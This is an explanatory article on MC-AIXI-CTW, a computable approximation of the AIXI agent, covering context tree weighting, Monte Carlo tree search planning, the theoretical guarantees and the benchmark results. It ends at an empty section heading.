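# MC-AIXI-CTW and other practical approximations of AIXI

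## AIXI's formula and the two parts that must be replaced

MC-AIXI-CTW is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, from rewards, how to act in an unfamiliar environment. It is a scaled-down version of AIXI, an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the structure of its formula but replaces the parts that are uncomputable or far too slow with calculations a computer can do in practice.

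Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter, William Uther and David Silver released a preprint in 2009. They presented a short version, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in July 2010. They published the full account, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2011, where the agent is called MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW).

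Until then it was unclear whether AIXI could guide the design of a working agent. Hutter had proved optimality theorems, but they assumed unlimited computing power and did not necessarily help anyone build a real agent. Veness and colleagues likened AIXI to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best choice when computation is unlimited and can still guide the design of practical methods. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still teach the techniques Veness and colleagues chose, context tree weighting for learning and Monte Carlo tree search for planning.

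### The problem and the formula

In each cycle, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The full sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and the agent has no other information. The general reinforcement learning problem is to build an agent that collects as much reward as possible in any environment.

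In the general reinforcement learning problem, an observation may not reveal the complete state of the world, so the agent may need to remember the past. In a maze where the agent sees only the walls next to it, for example, many squares look identical, and the agent can tell them apart only by using the record of its earlier moves. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out such cases by assuming that each observation reveals the complete state. In the general problem, an environment is a probability distribution over sequences of percepts, given the agent's actions. The only restriction is that an action cannot affect percepts that came before it.

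AIXI's answer to the problem fits on one line. At cycle $t$ it takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the horizon, the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits.

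The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum applies to one imagined future, a particular run of actions and percepts up to the horizon. It includes every program $q$ that, given the actions, prints exactly the percepts received so far followed by the imagined ones. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The total is the weight of that future. In line with Ockham's razor, futures that follow from the past by some short rule get most of the weight.

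The formula multiplies this weight by the future reward in square brackets. The remaining alternating maxima and sums form a calculation called expectimax. Working back from the last cycle, the agent averages the reward over the percepts that might follow each action and chooses the action with the highest average.

The alternation matters because the agent sees each percept before choosing again. Suppose only two programs fit the history, with equal weight. In one, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Any fixed plan for three presses has an expected reward of 1.5. Expectimax gives 2.5, because the first press shows which button gives the reward and the agent can use that knowledge for the next two. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore, because the later maxima already include the value of any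 information that is useful within the horizon.

### Learning, planning and why neither can run as written

In AIXI's formula, the sum over programs handles learning, and the chain of maxima and averages handles planning. Learning has no explicit step of its own. When a new percept arrives, the programs that would have printed something else drop out of the sum, which changes the predictions.

The learning part is uncomputable. Evaluating the sum exactly requires knowing which of infinitely many programs print the required percepts. Some programs run forever without printing them, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow (Turing's halting problem). A computer can approach the true value from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that succeed, but it cannot determine how much is still missing.

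*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) called AIXI "asymptotically computable", meaning that the successive answers of some procedure eventually settle on the right action, though extremely slowly and with no signal that they have settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon, under its original definition of value, is not computable even in this limiting sense. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite amount of calculation is guaranteed to reveal the tie. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one avoids this problem. With a modified definition of value, such an agent is computable in the limit for infinite horizons too. AIXI can therefore be approximated in principle, but this result does not establish how quickly.

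Planning, by contrast, is computable if the horizon is finite and the model of the environment is computable. Expectimax then always finishes, but the computation it needs multiplies with every extra cycle it looks ahead. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, each cycle has 64 branches, so looking ten cycles ahead means considering about $10^{18}$ futures. Even an agent that knew its environment perfectly would have to do this much computation at every move.

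### Earlier computable versions

The obvious fix is to limit the sum to programs with length at most $l$ and running time at most $t$. Hutter analyzed this approach but found it unsatisfactory. It takes $2^l$ times as much computation as brute-force planning in a single environment, which already performs poorly. In chess, he noted, the agent would be guaranteed to beat only brute-force players, which play badly in any reasonable amount of time.

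His better-known construction, AIXItl, runs programs that are candidate agents, whereas AIXI's formula sums over candidate environments. Each candidate must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. Before the first cycle, AIXItl searches all proofs up to some length and keeps only the candidates that provably never overestimate their reward, as measured against AIXI's own mixture. In every cycle, it runs each surviving candidate of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps and performs the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any candidate within these limits that has a short enough proof, when performance is measured by these justified estimates.

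The guarantee is impressive, but it requires an absurd amount of computation. Each cycle takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$, and even $l = 100$ bits, a very short program, allows about $10^{30}$ candidates. The proof search beforehand takes far longer still, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. The guarantee also has a gap, since a program that acts well but lacks a provable high claim will lose to one that has one. Hutter himself thought a direct implementation possible, at best, for toy environments.

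In 2008, Pankov proposed sampling programs instead of listing them, with real-world problems and limited computing resources in mind. His Monte Carlo method draws programs at random with a probability that matches their weight in AIXI's sum, so that a modest sample can approximate the whole sum. But the number of draws that plain sampling needs still grows exponentially with program length. If the shortest program that reproduces a history has 40 bits, random draws will find it about once in a trillion tries, and richer histories need longer programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes methods this close to AIXI's definition as impractical, with brute-force versions needing very rapidly growing computation for linear gains in intelligence.

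### Averaging over a smaller class

All of these attempts still use general programs. MC-AIXI-CTW still takes a weighted average over candidate environments, but it draws them from a much more limited set, called the model class. The general theory of Bayesian mixtures, which works for any countable class, justifies this.

A mixture model starts with a prior weight for each candidate. After every percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its candidate assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The mixture's prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

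Suppose a lever either pays or does not, and there are two models of it. Under model A, which has prior weight 1/4, the probability of a payment is 0.8. Under model B, which has prior weight 3/4, it is 0.2. The combined probability that the first pull pays is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. Now suppose the lever pays three times in a row.

| Payments seen | Weight of A | Weight of B | Predicted chance of a payment |
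|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Three payments are enough to overturn a prior that favoured B three to one. How well this works in general is the subject of Theorem 1 in the journal paper, which Veness and colleagues adapted from Hutter's earlier work. Write $\mu$ for the true environment, $\xi$ for the mixture, $\mathcal M$ for the model class and $w_0^\rho$ for the prior weight of model $\rho$. Then for any sequence of $n$ actions,

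$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb E_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{x}\bigl(\mu(x\mid h_k)-\xi(x\mid h_k)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\min_{\rho\in\mathcal M}\Bigl[\ln\frac{1}{w_0^\rho}+D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Bigr]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to and including the $k$th action, $x$ runs over the percepts that could come next, and $\mathbb E_\mu$ is the average over the histories that the true environment might produce. The left side is the expected squared difference between the true probabilities and the mixture's, summed over all $n$ cycles. On the right side, each model's score is the logarithm of its inverse prior weight plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{1:n}$, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the whole percept sequence are from the true ones. The bound is the lowest score among the models.

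The proof starts from the fact that the squared gap in each cycle is at most the divergence in that cycle. The divergences of the single cycles add up to the divergence of the whole sequence. Since the mixture is a sum that includes the term $w_0^\rho\rho$, it gives every sequence at least as much probability as that term does, so the divergence of the whole sequence is at most $-\ln w_0^\rho$.

If model A describes the lever correctly, its divergence is zero and the total error cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, even over a million pulls. The first prediction uses up 0.41 of that. If the lever instead pays 70% of the time, neither model is right. The weight still concentrates on A, the closer of the two, and the mixture goes on predicting roughly 0.8 forever. The bound then grows by about 0.03 per pull. The theorem also implies that a mixture whose predictions stay bad has no good model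 in its class, so the designer can look for the fault there.

AIXI is the case where the class contains every computable environment. For a computable $\mu$ the bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. If that program is 100 bits long, the bound on AIXI's total error is about 69. A small class that contains the same environment with prior weight 1/1000 has a bound of only about 6.9. A smaller class can therefore be a better choice than AIXI's for environments it fits, though the divergence term adds to the bound for those it doesn't.

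The theorem assumes that the agent computes the average over its class exactly. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examined what happens when a learned model only approximates the mixture. The error bound for an environment with prior weight $w$ then includes a term proportional to the approximation error times $1/w$, in addition to the term in $\ln(1/w)$. For a weight of one in a million, $\ln(1/w)$ is about 14 and $1/w$ is a million. Errors of this order actually occur in infinitely many computable environments.

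Theorem 1 also covers only prediction along the actions the agent takes, and accurate prediction there does not guarantee good decisions. An agent that never tries the second of two levers can predict the first perfectly and still be wrong about which gives more reward. Suwandi gives counterexamples of this type for approximate mixtures, and adds that a planner tends to seek out untested branches where its model is too optimistic.

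The remaining problem is computing the average. The straightforward method updates every model's weight after every percept, which is trivial for two models but infeasible for a class rich enough to be interesting. Veness and colleagues used context tree weighting, which computes the exact average over a very large class of models. Its time per prediction grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of models.

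## Learning: prediction by context tree weighting

Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens designed context tree weighting (CTW) to compress bit sequences from an unknown source (*The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, 1995). Compression is closely tied to prediction because, if a predictor gives a sequence probability $P$, a standard coder can store that sequence in fewer than $\log_2(1/P)+2$ bits. MC-AIXI-CTW uses CTW's predictor without the coder.

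### From percepts to bits

CTW predicts one bit at a time, so MC-AIXI-CTW encodes each action, observation and reward as a fixed-length block of bits. In the 4×4 grid test problem, where the agent searches for a rewarded corner, an action takes 2 bits, and an observation and a reward take 1 bit each. Rewards are binary integers, with a constant added where necessary so that none is negative.

The probability of a percept is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each conditional on the ones before it. If the observation bit has probability 0.9 and the reward bit then has probability 0.2, the percept has probability 0.18. To plan, the agent generates imaginary percepts by drawing their bits one by one from these probabilities.

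### Trees and their estimates

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and how many it uses depends on their values. For example, a tree with three leaves might give the next bit a probability of being 1 of 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. To predict the bit after 1110, the algorithm starts at the root, takes the branch for the last bit (0), then the branch for the bit before it (1), and reads 0.3 at the leaf. A model that always used the last two bits would need four probabilities, including separate ones for 01 and 11.

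The leaf probabilities have to come from experience. Each leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate:

$$\Pr(\text{next bit}=1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

A leaf with no data assigns probability 1/2 to a 1. After one 0, the probability of a 1 falls to 1/4, and after 99 zeros it is 1/200. The estimate never reaches zero, so the agent never treats a percept as impossible. The formula is a Bayesian average over every possible bias of a coin, with a prior that puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Willems and colleagues showed that learning the bias this way adds at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits to the code length of a sequence of length $n$, compared with knowing the bias from the start. For 1,000 coin flips, that is at most about 6 bits.

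### The prior over trees

The agent does not know which tree fits its environment, so it averages over all trees up to the context depth $D$. The prior weight of a tree is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the length of a binary code for its shape. Starting from the root, the code has a 1 for each node that splits and a 0 for each leaf. Leaves at depth $D$ need no symbol because they cannot split. The three-leaf tree above has the code 10100 if $D=3$, for a weight of 1/32, and the code 101 if $D=2$, for a weight of 1/8. The weights of all trees sum to one.

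Flipping a fair coin at each node to decide whether it splits gives the same prior, so half of the weight goes to the tree with a single leaf, which ignores the context. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) gives the share of the weight on trees no deeper than $d$ as $F(d)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12F(d-1)^2$, with $F(0)=\tfrac12$. About 78% of the weight is on trees of depth 4 or less. But at a context depth of 96, which several of the experiments use, about 2% is still on trees that reach the full depth.

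The prior penalises the number of branches in a tree. A tree that follows one context 20 bits back and stops early everywhere else has a 41-bit code, compared with about two million bits for a full tree of depth 20.

### Averaging over all the trees at once

Each extra level of depth roughly squares the number of trees. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 5 of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3, and 677 of depth at most 4. For a context depth of 96, the number of trees has about $10^{28}$ digits. CTW can average over all of them because they share subtrees.

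It stores a single context tree with a node for every context up to length $D$, adding nodes only when their contexts first occur. Every node, not just the leaves, keeps its own counts. From these it computes $K_s$, the probability that the KT estimator would have given to all the bits that followed context $s$. It also stores a weighted probability $P_s$, defined by

$$P_s=\begin{cases}K_s & \text{if } s \text{ has length } D\\[2pt] \tfrac12K_s+\tfrac12P_{0s}P_{1s} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

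Here $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that reach one bit further back than $s$. The first term is for a tree that stops at $s$ and treats all the bits at this node alike. The second is for a tree that splits there, sorting the bits by one more bit of the past. The two branches cover separate sets of bits, so their probabilities multiply.

Writing out the formula at the root for $D=2$ shows why this is enough:

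$$P_{\text{root}}=\tfrac12K_{\text{root}}+\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12K_0+\tfrac12K_{00}K_{10}\bigr)\bigl(\tfrac12K_1+\tfrac12K_{01}K_{11}\bigr)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, each with the coefficient 1/8. Together with the first term, that makes five terms, one for each tree of depth at most 2. Their coefficients are the prior weights of the trees. Willems and colleagues proved by induction that the same holds at any depth, so the weighted probability at the root is the exact Bayesian average over all trees up to that depth.

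A new bit changes only the nodes whose contexts match the bits just before it. These nodes form one path from the root to depth $D$, so each update changes $D+1$ nodes, or 97 for a context depth of 96.

### A worked example

Veness and colleagues illustrate context trees using a tree of depth 2 and the history 1001. The first two bits, 10, serve only as the initial context. The third bit, 0, follows the context 10, and the fourth bit, 1, follows the context 00.

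After the third bit, every node on the path has seen one 0, which the KT estimator gave probability 1/2. The weighted probability at the root is therefore also 1/2. After the fourth bit, the nodes hold these values:

| Context | Bits that followed it | KT probability | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
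| Root (any context) | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 5/32 |

The KT probability of 1/8 is the product of 1/2 for the 0 and 1/4 for the 1 that follows. For the context 0, the recursion gives ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16. At the root, it gives ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 3/16 × 1 = 5/32.

The probability CTW gave the fourth bit, a 1, is the new root value divided by the old one, or (5/32) ÷ (1/2) = 5/16.

Averaging over the five trees directly gives the same answer. Three of them, with a combined weight of 3/4, pool the contexts 00 and 10. The pooled data contain one 0, so these trees predict a 1 with probability 1/4. The other two trees, with a combined weight of 1/4, separate the contexts and have no data for 00, so they predict a 1 with probability 1/2. The average is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/16. The fourth bit was a 1, so the combined weight of the two trees that separate the contexts rises from 1/4 to 2/5.

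An earlier agent, Suematsu and Hayashi's BLHT, also learned suffix trees but predicted with only the most probable one. In this example, it would have to choose one tree after one or two bits. Veness and colleagues point out that averaging over trees also allows a much stronger convergence result.

### Two changes for agents

Standard CTW predicts every bit in the sequence, but an agent chooses its own actions and needs only the probabilities of the percepts that follow. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore adds the action bits to the history without updating any counts for them. Later predictions can then depend on the actions, but the model doesn't learn to predict the actions themselves.

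The 2010 conference version made only this change and used one tree for all percept bits. A single tree can mix statistics for bits with different meanings. In the 4×4 grid, the observation bit is always the same, while the reward bit sometimes signals success. A node with a short context may pool the two and so give a wrong estimate of the chance of a reward. A deep enough tree might distinguish observation bits from reward bits, but only if the encoding happens to make this possible.

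The journal version gives each bit of the percept its own tree, a method Veness and colleagues call factored action-conditional CTW, or FAC-CTW. The tree for the $i$th bit uses a context of $D+i-1$ bits: the $i-1$ earlier bits of the same percept and the $D$ bits before them. The reward can thus depend on the observation that arrives with it, and all the trees reach equally far into the past. Treating each whole percept as one symbol would also have avoided the confusion, but then the agent could not learn, for example, that one bit of an observation indicates a wall.

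With $k$ percept bits, a model is a choice of $k$ trees, one for each bit. The number of models is the product of the numbers of trees for each bit, but the average over all models splits into $k$ separate averages, so the total computing time is just the sum of the times for each bit. For the Pac-Man problem, with 24 percept bits and a context depth of 96, the agent updates about 2,600 nodes per cycle, and this number does not grow with the length of the history. In every test, FAC-CTW performed as well as the single tree or slightly better.

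### The formula beside AIXI's

With this model in place, the agent's ideal action has the same formula as AIXI's except for the last sum, which weighs each imagined future. For AIXI, that sum can be written over environments $\rho$ instead of programs:

$$\text{AIXI:}\quad\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:t+m}\mid a_{1:t+m})$$

$$\text{MC-AIXI-CTW:}\quad\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(x_{1:t+m}\mid M,a_{1:t+m})$$

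$K(\rho)$ is again the length of the shortest program for $\rho$, and $\Gamma(M)$ is the total code length of the $k$ trees in model $M$. Both sums give simple models more weight, but MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's universal class with sets of suffix trees.

The restriction also changes what counts as simple. Suppose the agent gets a reward whenever the last 20 bits contain an odd number of ones. A program of a few lines can express this rule, so AIXI would give it substantial weight. A suffix tree has to list all of the roughly one million possible contexts, because changing any one bit changes the answer. The code for this tree is about two million bits long, so its prior weight is negligible.

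### What the theory guarantees

The guarantees apply to stationary $n$-Markov environments. In an $n$-Markov environment, the next percept depends only on the last $n$ cycles and the current action. The environment is stationary if this dependence never changes. If $n$ cycles fit within the context depth, some set of trees with the right leaf probabilities describes the environment exactly.

The agent's trees start without those probabilities and must estimate them, so its model class does not strictly contain the true environment. Veness and colleagues show that this has little effect, because the divergence between the right trees with estimated probabilities and the true environment grows only logarithmically. By Theorem 1, the general error bound for mixtures, the cumulative squared prediction error grows at most as $\log n$, where $n$ now stands for the number of cycles, so the average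 error per cycle shrinks towards zero as $\log n/n$.

How soon this helps depends on the size of the tree. For one tree with $L$ leaves and a sequence of $n\ge L$ bits, Willems and colleagues show that learning the leaf probabilities adds at most $L\bigl(\tfrac12\log_2(n/L)+1\bigr)$ bits to the code length. With 10,000 bits of experience, this is about 60 bits for 10 leaves and about 2,700 for 1,000 leaves. If there are more leaves than bits of experience, the bound is $n$ bits, which guarantees nothing better than guessing every bit with a fair coin. Describing the tree adds another $\Gamma$ bits.

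Veness and colleagues extend the result from percepts to rewards. For any fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), the agent's estimates of future reward converge to the true values in the same class of environments. The cumulative squared error again grows as the logarithm of time, but the bound is multiplied by the cube of the longest horizon, a factor of 1,000 for a horizon of 10 cycles.

Acting well also requires the environment to be ergodic, meaning that some policy makes every possible stretch of $n$ cycles occur again and again, so the agent can recover from any mistake. An environment with a trapdoor that leads to a permanently worse place is not ergodic. For a countable class of stationary, ergodic $n$-Markov environments, Veness and colleagues prove that the average reward of an agent planning to the end of its life approaches the optimum as its lifespan grows.

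"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" then argues that MC-AIXI-CTW should inherit this property, but concedes that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The KT estimator averages over a continuous range of probabilities, so the agent's model class is uncountable and the theorem does not cover it. The paper responds that a fine grid of probabilities would behave almost identically and would make the class countable. This seems reasonable, and a computer works with finite precision anyway. A bigger gap is that the theorem assumes exact planning over the agent's whole remaining life, whereas the agent in the experiments looked between 2 and 12 cycles ahead.

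### Where the model class runs out

The context depth is measured in bits, so the length of the agent's memory depends on how many bits each cycle takes. Veness and colleagues' settings for their nine test problems work out as follows, counting the bits of the current action:

| Problem | Bits per cycle | Context depth | Memory in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 96 | 24 |
| 1d-maze | 3 | 32 | 10.7 |
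| Cheese maze | 11 | 96 | 8.7 |
| Tiger | 11 | 96 | 8.7 |
| Extended tiger | 13 | 96 | 7.4 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 6 | 32 | 5.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 8 | 42 | 5.3 |
| Pac-Man | 26 | 96 | 3.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 64 | 2.6 |

A short memory matters more in some problems than in others. In tic-tac-toe, each observation shows the whole board, so the agent hardly needs a memory. In the 4×4 grid, the observations contain no information, so the agent can infer its position only from its own moves and rewards, but a memory of 24 cycles is plenty for that. A short memory is a bigger problem in Pac-Man, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings in a large maze, and a ghost it last saw five moves ago has no effect on its predictions.

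The node counts cover the agent's whole life, but they record only what usually follows each context. If a sign at the start of a long corridor shows which of two doors hides a reward, and the sign has dropped out of the context by the time the agent reaches the doors, more experience will not help the agent choose between them. No fixed context depth is enough for environments that require unbounded memory. A later version of CTW removes the depth limit, but its worst-case time to generate a bit grows with the length of the history.

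Increasing the depth also helps less than one might hope, because a suffix tree can reach an old bit only by branching on all the newer ones. If the reward depends on a single bit followed by 20 irrelevant random bits, the tree must learn the same rule separately for each of about a million combinations of the irrelevant bits. The environment is $n$-Markov and all the guarantees hold, but the agent would need an impractical amount of experience.

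For the same reasons, Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real-world images or audio. Even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, more than ten times the largest context depth they used, and a pixel's neighbour in the row above is 32 bits away. The limit also affects text. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses CTW as a general-purpose learner for text with a context depth of 20 bits, which covers only two and a half bytes, or about two and a half letters of English. To go beyond $n$-Markov environments, *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) keeps the weighting method but uses logical features of the history as context instead of the most recent bits.

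## Planning by sampled futures, and how the agent performed

Context tree weighting gives the agent a probability for any imagined percept, but the agent still has to look ahead to choose an action. Exact expectimax would take too much computation, so MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures instead. In Pac-Man, an action takes 2 bits, an observation 16 and a reward 8, so the encoding allows $2^{26}$ combinations per cycle and $2^{104}$, or about $2\times10^{31}$, futures of four cycles, of which the agent samples 500.

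Most of those bit patterns never occur in the game, and a planner that draws percepts from the agent's model will mostly draw likely ones. The planner, ρUCT, also samples actions more often when they look promising. It extends UCT, a search method that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006 and that other researchers used successfully in computer Go. ρUCT replaces UCT's search over environment states with a search over histories, so it can plan even when observations do not reveal the state.

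### One simulation, step by step

The planner builds a search tree with the current history at its root. Decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action, alternate with chance nodes, where the model supplies a percept. Decision nodes correspond to the maxima in expectimax, and chance nodes to the averages. Each node stores $T$, the number of simulations that have passed through it, and $\hat V$, the mean reward those simulations collected from that node to the horizon.

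A simulation starts at the root and works its way down. At a decision node with history $h$, it first tries any action it has not tried there before, in random order. Once it has tried them all, it selects

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\left[\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of cycles left before the horizon, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest rewards possible in one cycle, and $C$ is a positive constant. The first term is the action's average return so far, scaled so that the best and worst possible returns differ by 1. The second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried.

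Suppose a node has had 100 visits, 80 through action A, with a scaled mean of 0.6, and 20 through action B, with a scaled mean of 0.5. If $C=1$, the bonuses are 0.24 for A and 0.48 for B, so the next simulation tries B. If $C=0.1$, it tries A again. A lower $C$ therefore makes the search tree deeper and narrower.

After each action, the model draws a percept bit by bit. If this percept has not come up at that point in the tree before, the planner adds a node for it. It has no statistics to guide it beyond the new node, so it plays out the remaining cycles with random actions and with percepts from the model. This part is called the rollout. At the horizon, the planner goes back up the path and updates every node on it:

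$$\hat V\leftarrow\frac{T\hat V+R}{T+1},\qquad T\leftarrow T+1$$

where $R$ is the reward that the simulation collected from that node onwards. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest mean at the root.

These means include the results of many poor random choices, so they start out too low. With more simulations, the selection formula picks the best action far more often than the others, and the mean approaches the value that expectimax would have computed. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved this convergence for UCT, and Veness and colleagues extend the proof by treating every history as a state. The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many simulations, but four actions over four cycles make 256 action sequences, so 500 simulations average only about two per sequence.

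### Learning inside an imagined future

The agent learns from each real percept before choosing its next action. To account for this, the planner updates the context trees with every simulated percept as if it were real. Without these updates, the planner in the two-button example would undervalue the first press, which reveals the right button.

After each simulation, the agent must restore its context trees to their earlier state. Copying the trees beforehand would be too slow, so it undoes the updates in reverse order. Making and undoing these updates still makes the agent slow. In Pac-Man, each simulated cycle updates 2,600 nodes, so 500 simulations of four cycles each take about 5 million node updates for a single action, and undoing them takes about as many again.

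### Why the agent needs random actions

In theory, MC-AIXI-CTW, like AIXI, needs no separate rule for exploring. But AIXI can plan over its whole lifetime, and so account for every later benefit of new information, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW looks ahead at most 12 cycles.

Suppose an unfamiliar action loses the agent 5 points but has an even chance of revealing a way to earn one extra point in every later cycle. An agent with 100 cycles remaining should try it, because the expected gain is almost 50 points. Within a planning horizon of four cycles, the expected gain is at most 1.5 points, so the planner will never select the action and the agent will never learn whether it leads to the extra points.

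Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take a random action with probability $\epsilon\gamma^t$ at cycle $t$, where both constants are slightly below 1. In Pac-Man, this probability is almost 1 at the start, 37% after 100,000 cycles and 8% after 250,000. In tic-tac-toe it is still 61% after half a million cycles, whereas in a four-cell maze it falls below 1% within about 450. The algorithm was the same for every problem, but they chose these constants, the context depth and the horizon separately for each one.

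"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" lists exploration as one of the agent's two main limitations, along with its restricted model class. The paper calls the full Bayesian solution "computationally intractable" unless the horizon is unrealistically small. Other researchers had already found exploration methods with proven guarantees for environments with fully visible states, but in 2011 it was an open question whether similar methods exist for Bayesian agents that learn from histories.

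### Results on eight small problems

The best possible score is known for eight of the nine test problems. Three of these are small mazes, in which the agent sees either nothing useful or only the walls around it. In Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the gold's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position with 85% accuracy. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before it can open a door. The other three are tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards.

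The agent learned with random exploration switched on. At various points, Veness and colleagues switched it off and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows what the agent, running on a workstation with two quad-core processors, needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on six of the problems.

| Problem | Reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
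|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. Playing scissors breaks even on average, but one round in three is a loss to rock, which guarantees a win in the next round. A quarter of all rounds are therefore certain wins, so the best average score is 0.25 per round, and the agent scored exactly that.

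In Tiger, the best policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard behind one door two more times than behind the other, which earns about 1.08 points per cycle. The agent's 1.12 must include some luck, since a single wrong door changes a 5,000-cycle average by 0.02. The wide range of rewards probably helps explain why the problem needs so many simulations. With a horizon of 5, the selection formula divides returns by 550, so the 11-point difference between finding the gold and listening once more shrinks to 0.02. The planner needs many samples before such a small difference outweighs the bonus for rarely tried actions.

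Kuhn poker required almost no search, but the agent needed 5 million rounds of experience. It holds one of three cards and sees whether its opponent has bet or passed, which makes six situations with two possible actions each. Its opponent played a game-theoretically optimal strategy, against which the second player can earn at most 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. Such a small edge is hard to detect because luck decides most rounds. The agent's reported 0.06 per round matches this maximum to within the precision of the test. Veness and colleagues were most impressed by this result because the agent knew neither the rules nor its opponent's strategy.

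In tic-tac-toe, a win earns 2 points, so 0.60 points per move means a win about every 3.3 moves, and a win takes at least three. The hard part was learning the rules. According to the 2009 preprint, the agent spent much of its first hundred thousand moves learning not to play on occupied squares. The agent learned this quickly when Veness and colleagues gave the model one extra piece of context, whether the last move had been legal.

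"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" compares the agent with two earlier general-purpose learners. U-Tree, from 1996, also sorts histories with a suffix tree, and adds a branch when a statistical test indicates that it would help predict future reward. Active-LZ combines a predictor based on Lempel–Ziv compression with a table of learned values, and provably approaches optimal play in $n$-Markov environments. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem in the comparison.

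Active-LZ learned much more slowly than MC-AIXI-CTW. In rock-paper-scissors, its published results were still short of the optimum after 100 million cycles, while the 2010 version of MC-AIXI-CTW reached it within one million. Active-LZ also has to go through every possible percept on each cycle, which was not feasible in tic-tac-toe, where the board has 19,683 encodings. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its statistical tests were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take two days.

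The comparison has weaknesses. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own. Both rivals also choose actions from stored values without searching, and on small problems they need less computing time per action. The results therefore show that MC-AIXI-CTW learned more from the same amount of experience, but not which agent makes the best use of a given amount of computing.

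### How little planning the problems required

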